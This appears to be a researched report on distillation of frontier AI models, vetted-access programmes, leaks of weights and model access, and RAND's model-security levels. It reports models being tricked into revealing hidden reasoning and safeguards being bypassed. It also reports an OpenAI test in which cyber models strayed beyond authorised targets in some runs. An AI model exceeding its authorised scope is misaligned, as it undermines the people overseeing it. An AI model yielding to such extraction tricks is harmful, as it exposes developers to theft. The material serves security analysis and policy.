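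Other American developers have reported similar campaigns. Google described one with more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

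The American government went further the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

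They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered. The public had had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3's release on July 16. Moonshot could have gathered plenty of answers in that time, but it would have had to add them in the last stages of training.

### How much text the followers collected

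In Interconnects, Lambert converted the February figures into tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax had together made about 16.4 million exchanges. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens.

DeepSeek needed far less data to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models than Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's calculation. CNAS puts R1's own fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens. Public training sets are also much smaller. OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, and the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion.

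CNAS writes that the data would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even if the three accused companies had divided it. An equal split would give each company 50 to 130 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times CNAS's figure for R1. The actual split was far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 3.75 billion tokens, less than either estimate of R1's set, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

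By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Only some of those tokens would have become training data. Followers spend many tokens on processing and filtering to get a few good examples, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The volumes are good evidence that several companies had enough material to matter, but not of how much it improved their models.

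### How much computing power it saves

The best public example is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it had all of R1's reasoning and did not need to trick anyone. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Size here means the number of weights the model uses for each token.

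| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A developer could therefore make distillation look very effective or rather disappointing by choosing the test. Epoch AI measured the benefit of distillation by the computing power needed to pre-train an equally good model, and found a saving of several times on GPQA and of multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

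Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

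Epoch AI thinks, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation can bring a follower very close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. That would help explain Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose elevenfold saving in computing power over GPT-5 should have taken about 28 months of ordinary progress in algorithms. If distillation accounted for a threefold saving, the remaining 3.7-fold saving would still take 15 months, so distillation on this scale could explain a good part of Moonshot's speed but not all.

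### What the answers leave out

A follower has to pre-train a large, strong model of its own before distillation is much use. This is one reason Toner thinks the method can't copy a model whole. The table above gives some idea of what happens when the student model is too small.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to replace with another model's answers, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and the teacher model can only grade them. Lambert argues that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is now just the start of a long training process. As developers get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning, distillation contributes a smaller share.

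Copying from the best available model doesn't always work. Lambert says researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers made the student model worse, and the teams behind open reasoning models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. The best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody would have guessed. That weakens the case for withholding a frontier model, since a follower may learn nearly as much from a model it can already use.

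Followers can, however, gain abilities they did not ask about. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its answers, can help people achieve dangerous results in biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either subject. This seems to happen because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. Distillation does not copy the original model's safeguards, so it can undo a restriction meant to prevent misuse even if it hardly shortens the lead.

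A distilled model can even outperform the model it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A Chinese company could in principle also surpass a model it distills from, though Anthropic had the advantage of unlimited access to Opus.

### The disagreement over its importance

CNAS thinks distillation is important enough that the government should act before anyone has measured it properly. As evidence, it cites the scale of the campaigns and a Fudan University researcher, Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has few companies selling the kind of expert-written training data that American developers buy, so Chinese developers may be getting that data from American models instead.

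Toner agrees that Chinese companies are distilling American models and benefiting from it. But Toner thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists, and doubts that distillation is the main reason the companies keep up. Lambert would not call distillation a crucial factor, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the gap, in months.

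Benchmark scores can't show whether Chinese companies copied abilities from American models' answers. CNAS says that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag in abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if the Chinese models had learned from American models' answers on technical subjects, but also if Chinese companies had spent their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

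Training the same model with and without the distilled answers would show how much they helped, but it would be expensive. Researchers would also need a Chinese company's starting model and private data, which outsiders do not have, and the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American providers. CNAS suggests smaller experiments as a partial substitute, but warns that their results may not carry over to the largest models. Such experiments are feasible, since *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports a controlled study with teacher and student models of up to 12.6 billion weights.

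The experiment would need a third version of the model to measure the effect of restricting access. One version would be trained without outside answers, one with answers from the best model on sale, and one with answers from a model that its developer withholds. The difference in performance between the last two would be the follower's loss from not being able to buy the withheld model. If that difference were 2.2 points on Epoch's index, the restriction would set the follower back about two months at the recent pace of 1.1 points a month. American developers could run this experiment on an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's secret data, though they would have to guess at the rest of the follower's training.

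### Hiding the reasoning and spotting the accounts

Withholding a model is the most complete defence. All the distillation campaigns that Anthropic detected between February and September targeted models on general sale, not Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is the best evidence so far that controlled access stops distillation of the restricted model itself, though Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

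However, safeguards that protect a developer's best model can lead followers to distill other models instead, including a competitor's. Z.ai first tried to distill Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

Developers who sell access to their models try to hide the models' reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference instead of the full reasoning, which lets a customer's software continue a conversation without seeing how the model reasoned. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations, and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the developer then used the ones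 that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that stops nearly every trick can still fail, because the attacker only has to find one that works and repeat it.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way to trick the model into revealing that reasoning. The restriction may also inconvenience honest programmers who shorten or correct earlier messages. Hiding the reasoning also prevents any customer from checking how the model reached a strange answer.

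Another defence is to look for accounts that are being used together. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used details of the requests to identify particular researchers. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Even so, when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Resellers make tracing harder by mixing requests from many customers.

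The developer also sees only part of the traffic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. CNAS proposes that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which would let them spot a campaign spread over several services without reading text from each other's customers. It says uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has slowed such cooperation.

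Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest customers, because distillers are so rare. Suppose a service has 30 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 30,000 honest ones. The developer could ask all the flagged customers to prove their identity, which would inconvenience the honest ones much less than a ban.

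### Altered and marked answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the follower gets less from the answers it pays for. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They made the teacher more likely to pick tokens that would make its reasoning less useful as training data. Students trained on the altered reasoning did considerably worse on mathematics problems than students trained on ordinary reasoning. Stronger alterations also made the teacher less accurate.

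That trade-off is awkward when the suspicion is wrong, because a customer can complain about a banned account but may never notice a slightly worse answer. The followers may well notice, since their systems, according to the agencies, already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures.

Marking the answers does less harm to users. The developer biases the teacher's choice of words in a pattern too faint for a reader to see, and a student trained on enough of the text picks up the same bias. The developer can then test a rival's model for the bias, which could help to prove distillation but doesn't prevent it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues found that a follower could remove the inherited mark, either by paraphrasing the answers in a targeted way before training or by correcting for the bias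 afterwards. The second method kept what the student had learned and took little extra computing power.

### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on April 23. Its main finding, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, is that foreign entities based mainly in China are extracting American models' abilities on an industrial scale, using proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to break its rules). The memorandum commits the government to share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, according to The Next Web. The office also acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale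 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported.

The September advisory delivered some of the promised information, but penalties have been slower. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Listing one might not achieve much by itself, because the Commerce Department does not treat API access to a model as a controlled export. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to forbid American companies from serving the worst offenders. China warned in September that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

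Congress has been considering H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week after its introduction on April 15.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). In July, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) that the full House had passed the bill. It probably mistook the committee's vote for a House vote, since the committee's is the only vote mentioned in a Taiwanese news report from later that month, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

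Critics object that the bill relies heavily on whether someone has broken a company's terms of service, which vary between companies and can change at any time. They would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, so that it doesn't simply repeat allegations from that company's American competitors.

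A narrower bipartisan bill to develop federal guidance on resisting distillation followed in October (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

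## Whether access rules keep out the people they are meant to exclude

The Chinese companies that distilled Claude were not allowed to use it. They gained access with false identities, which work well against the light checks on ordinary accounts. Vetted-access programmes check users much more thoroughly, and as of September Anthropic had reported no distillation campaign against the models it reserves for these programmes. Outsiders have still gained access to restricted models, usually through someone the developer had authorised.

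### What a developer can check

CNAS sorts the evidence about a customer into four kinds: identity (such as email address, payment method and account age), network (where requests come from and whether the sender is hiding it), the content of prompts, and behavior over time. Comparing these is often more useful than looking at any one alone. For example, an account with a billing address in Texas that always connects from Singapore deserves closer review.

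A location block is the simplest rule to automate, but it checks only the IP address of the last machine in the connection. A customer in Shanghai who connects through a rented server in Singapore appears to be in Singapore. Anthropic's ban on firms with majority Chinese ownership is harder to enforce, because a subsidiary that is actually in Singapore passes a location check and the developer has to find out who owns it. A contract can forbid such firms from signing up and give the developer grounds to close their accounts, but someone still has to identify them.

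### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet security customers

OpenAI's vetted-access programme is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026): Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced research, such as testing whether an attack works. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests involving advanced attack techniques.

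| Access in August 2026 | Who could have it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Any customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved customers in the higher tier | 95.0% |

For the most dangerous requests, then, almost everything depends on who gets into Red. Blue mainly spares defenders from refusals in more routine work.

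OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels differed in an earlier version of the programme. GPT-5.5 refuses when an ordinary user asks for a demonstration attack on a published software flaw. For a vetted user, it writes the attack but won't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to fewer customers, writes the attack and runs it.

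Under the current rules, individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI asks applicants to describe their organisation and the work they want to do, and to provide evidence of who they are. It warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, the extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in.

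GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires separate approval in addition to Red. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that API requests must also come from approved networks by default. Someone who stole an access key would therefore also need to get inside the customer's network.

Anthropic builds more of the restriction into the models it sells to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), those models block most security work, and qualifying professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing, its April programme for finding flaws in critical software, into the Specialized Access tier. Its newest restricted model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also open only to vetted organisations.

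Customers give up some privacy in return. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes closer monitoring in exchange for models without their filters. Monitoring usually means keeping records, and OpenAI does not automatically let Daybreak customers opt out of having their data stored. Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days even for Fable 5, which it sold to the public, so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It said this had hurt it with customers.

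A model used by a vetted researcher can still go beyond the targets the researcher authorised. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would do this by giving it a hard assignment surrounded by other services that were easy to break into. Riley reported that it strayed in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it added explicit safety instructions.

### Resellers that pool customers

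Some resellers are ordinary businesses. OpenRouter, for example, lets a programmer reach models from many developers through one account, and sends each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for the job. CNAS points out that the developer may see OpenRouter's credentials and network address in place of the customer's. OpenRouter knows who the customer is but has no obligation to tell the developer. People running a large distillation campaign can also spread their requests over several developers, so that no developer sees the full volume.

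CNAS calls resellers that make a business of getting around access rules "transfer stations". They sell access to American models on Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao, and the most successful seller of Claude access has recorded more than 50,000 transactions. Free software handles the accounts and billing, and rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, hide where requests come from. One operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. It also claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though resellers have reason to exaggerate.

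Most of a transfer station's customers may only want help with code or translation, and their requests help hide a distiller's. But the distiller's prompts still have to reach the model, so a developer that can't identify the sender can look for suspicious questions.

Legal action is slow and reaches few of the people involved. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS warns that operators can start again under a new company name.

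These resellers mainly get around the rules for ordinary accounts, such as country bans. To offer GPT-6 Cyber, a transfer station would need a vetted customer willing to break its agreement, or a way into a vetted customer's network. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or relaying requests for others.

### Cloud providers and partners

When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon's privacy promise can prevent Anthropic from seeing the requests. Amazon can see all four kinds of evidence, but it has less reason than Anthropic to look for distillation. CNAS notes that cloud providers profit from offering a wide choice of models and also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Even a provider that wants to help may have the relevant records scattered among its security, trust-and-safety and commercial teams, and its contract with the developer may leave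 unclear who is responsible for acting.

Developers also offer some restricted models through cloud providers. Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber through Amazon. These customers are still vetted, but if a customer's employee misuses the model, the developer may depend on the cloud provider to notice.

Partners can extend access to people the developer has never checked. Daybreak customers are not normally allowed to put the restricted models into products for others. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would let companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build them into security products and services. This lets many small organisations that would never apply for access benefit from the models. It also means OpenAI has to rely on partners such as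 Accenture to know who their clients are and what those clients are doing.

### LLaMA and Mistral: leaks of the weights

Meta meant to release LLaMA, its 2023 language model, gradually to researchers and selected partners. The weights appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford. Some people speculate that the leak was deliberate.

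Meta had given approved users a copy of the model's weights, so it could not reverse the leak. Volkov and colleagues credit the leak with starting a wave of work on open language models, so followers in general benefited. They do not name a competitor that used it to catch up with Meta, and it would be hard to separate the leak's effect from that of Meta's own later decision to publish the weights of Llama 2.

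Mistral, a French competitor, then trained a model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few early customers. In January 2024 that model appeared on 4chan too. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers, VentureBeat reported. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored as less precise numbers to make the file smaller. It also carried a hidden mark identifying it as Mistral's.

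Mensch called it an old model, but The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users it equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's best open model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The leak was again permanent. The mark could help prove where the file came from, but it couldn't stop anyone from running it. In his public response, Mensch suggested that the page hosting the model credit Mistral. No rival is known to have used the file to close a gap with Mistral, and the file did not contain the company's strongest models.

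Developers could avoid such leaks by never giving customers the weights, and the recent programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic work that way. But Volkov and colleagues argue that outside auditors sometimes need more than an API. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, for instance, have to measure how its calculations change as they adjust it. Volkov and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in guarded rooms without phones or storage devices, or on laptops with no USB ports or printer connections. An auditor could still memorise or photograph something from the laptop's screen, but could not leave with a file of many gigabytes.

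### Mythos Preview: unauthorised use without the weights

A small group on a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg found that the group got in through an outside contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. A person working for a contractor was apparently involved. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group also had to work out where the model was hosted, and that information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, helped them.

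Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The group could send the model requests, but the reports do not suggest that it obtained the weights. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It still had access when the story appeared on April 21, so the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks.

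The users reportedly said they were curious and had not used Mythos Preview for attacks. Nothing in these reports connects them to a rival developer. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". The group's success suggests that a capable spy agency could have done the same, but it isn't evidence that one did.

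A leak like this increases the risk of misuse more than it threatens the lead. One skilled criminal with a few hours of access might find a flaw worth exploiting. A follower that wanted training data would need far more answers from the model, and a handful of unauthorised users would probably attract attention if they tried to collect them. Alibaba was caught even though it spread its campaign against Claude over thousands of accounts.

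### The June order: a rule that Anthropic could not apply

The Trump administration started June 2026 with a voluntary approach. An executive order on June 2 set up a framework for developers to offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days of security checks before release. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reported more than three weeks later that officials had not finished developing the framework.

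On June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique reveal a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and said that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry thought the action had a factual basis.

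Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* attributes a more specific reason to the company, that it could not reliably apply a nationality rule in real time. That is easy to believe, because a payment card and a network address may show where someone lives but don't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American neighbour. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a passport check stopped 99.9%, 100,000 would still get through, and each could count as a violation.

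Business customers had the same difficulty with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check, among other things, for software that switches automatically to a developer's newest model. Companies also had to be careful when replacing the model, since they might have promised clients that they would test or handle their data in a certain way.

The order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as its foreign customers, from the company's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American developers to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using American models.

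Shortly before the order ended, officials let a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5 again. The order ended on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

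In this case, the rule failed by shutting out the Americans it was supposed to leave alone. No weights leaked, and there was no unauthorised use. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, including anyone who wanted to distil it. Competitors could keep selling their own models in the meantime, but no rival is known to have gained any of the restricted models' abilities as a result.

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol later that month was much easier to apply, because it admitted only a short list of approved partners. A developer using such a list has to investigate only those partners, whereas a rule that excludes every foreigner requires it to learn something about each customer. But a short list also excludes almost everyone who would have used the model harmlessly.

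### How leakage grows with the number admitted

Lindner thought a leak of Mythos Preview was nearly inevitable, because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports the general worry. If each of n people has the same small chance p of leaking access, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in 10,000 over the life of a programme, a figure invented for illustration.

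| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2 |

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and added 150 in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). If each organisation had 100 users, the expansion would move the project from the third row of the table to the fourth. The real increase in risk could be larger, since the new members included hospitals and water companies, which may have weaker security than Apple or Google. It could be smaller if each new member gave access to only a few specialists.

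Better checks on accounts can offset some of this growth. If hardware keys and approved networks cut p to one in 100,000, the chance of a leak among 20,000 people falls from 86% to 18%. However, leaks are not independent. A contractor that serves ten member organisations could expose its accounts at all ten through one mistake, and a count of members or authorised users would not include that risk.

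The chance of a first leak matters most when a developer shares a model's weights, because that leak is permanent. If the developer sells only use of the model, how quickly it notices a leak also matters. Two leaks of 14 days each, about the minimum length of the Mythos Preview case, add up to 28 days of unauthorised use. If the developer found each leak within two days, the total would be at most four days.

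A developer can also limit how many answers each account can get. With a cap of 10,000 a day, an undetected account would yield at most 140,000 answers in two weeks. That is slightly fewer than the 150,000 exchanges disclosed in February, which Lambert expected to do little for DeepSeek's next model.

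## How well developers can protect weights and research secrets

Even a developer that never gives customers its weights must keep them on machines that some of its employees, AI agents and often a cloud provider can reach. Developers can already make a model hard for criminals to steal, but keeping out the most capable states would take changes that nobody has completed. Some research secrets are so short that no technical barrier will stop them from leaking.

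### RAND's 38 ways to steal a model

The usual benchmark is still RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
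| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker has not discovered |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a security product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code |
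| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that computers give off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that has access |
| People | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Limits on customers help against only a few of these methods, chiefly distillation, which RAND counts among the attacks specific to AI.

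Some of the 38 attack methods are cheap. For $180, anyone can buy a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Other methods require a state's resources. RAND's experts scored each method by how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company. Eight methods got the lowest score for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups but a higher score for states, so a company that had considered only criminals could overlook them.

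Strong protection against one method of theft does not make up for weak protection against another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has five independent ways in, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the developer closes one completely, that chance falls only to 34%. If the developer instead halves the chance that each one works, it falls to 23%.

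### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) for withstanding each class. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular updates, access logs |
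| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption during use, limits on output built into hardware, four layers |
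| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 covers them together with criminal groups, because RAND thinks stopping either takes a similar investment.

The same country can appear at both level 4 and level 5. The leading states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year, but they make a level-5 effort for only a handful of targets. A developer at level 4 could therefore become unsafe even if its security stayed the same, because its next model was valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a priority.

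RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because states know about many software flaws that nobody else has found. If a state has an even chance of defeating each layer, it gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. These odds apply only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, a state that compromises that administrator can defeat them all.

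The levels are a rough guide, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought the level-3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

### What the main defences stop

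Limiting how many employees can reach the weights helps against both spies and hackers, because bribing an employee without access or stealing their password achieves little. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can make such cuts more workable by letting researchers run or adjust the model and returning only the results, since most staff never need to read the weights file itself.

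AI agents also need accounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional access controls were not built for. From April, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

Requiring approval from two people stops a single employee from copying the weights. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, and the thief can't choose who approves the request, only about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two accomplices. But the second person may approve a plausible request without looking closely, and a hacker who controls both people's computers can approve it for them.

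Developers can also harden the machines that hold the weights, mostly by limiting what those machines can do. A server that runs only a short list of approved programs has fewer flaws to exploit and won't run a thief's software. At level 4, RAND recommends that even staff computers have few functions. At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection except where customers are using the model.

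Encryption usually protects a file while it is stored or sent. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside a protected area. The processor receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. It also can't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that leaks them.

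Encryption during use matters most when a developer rents its computers. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud provider. Anthropic has promised to withstand industrial spies. The essay takes that promise to cover spies at the companies that host its models, and argues that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand them. A person at Anthropic replied that, in their impression, the company was well protected even against partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the answer depends on details that neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies would want to publish.

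Developers can vet and monitor the staff who must have access. RAND recommends an insider-threat programme at level 3, occasional tests of employees' integrity at level 4, and supervision of everyone who enters the most secure area at level 5. Its experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they differed widely in their estimates of how well bribery, extortion and planted job candidates would work.

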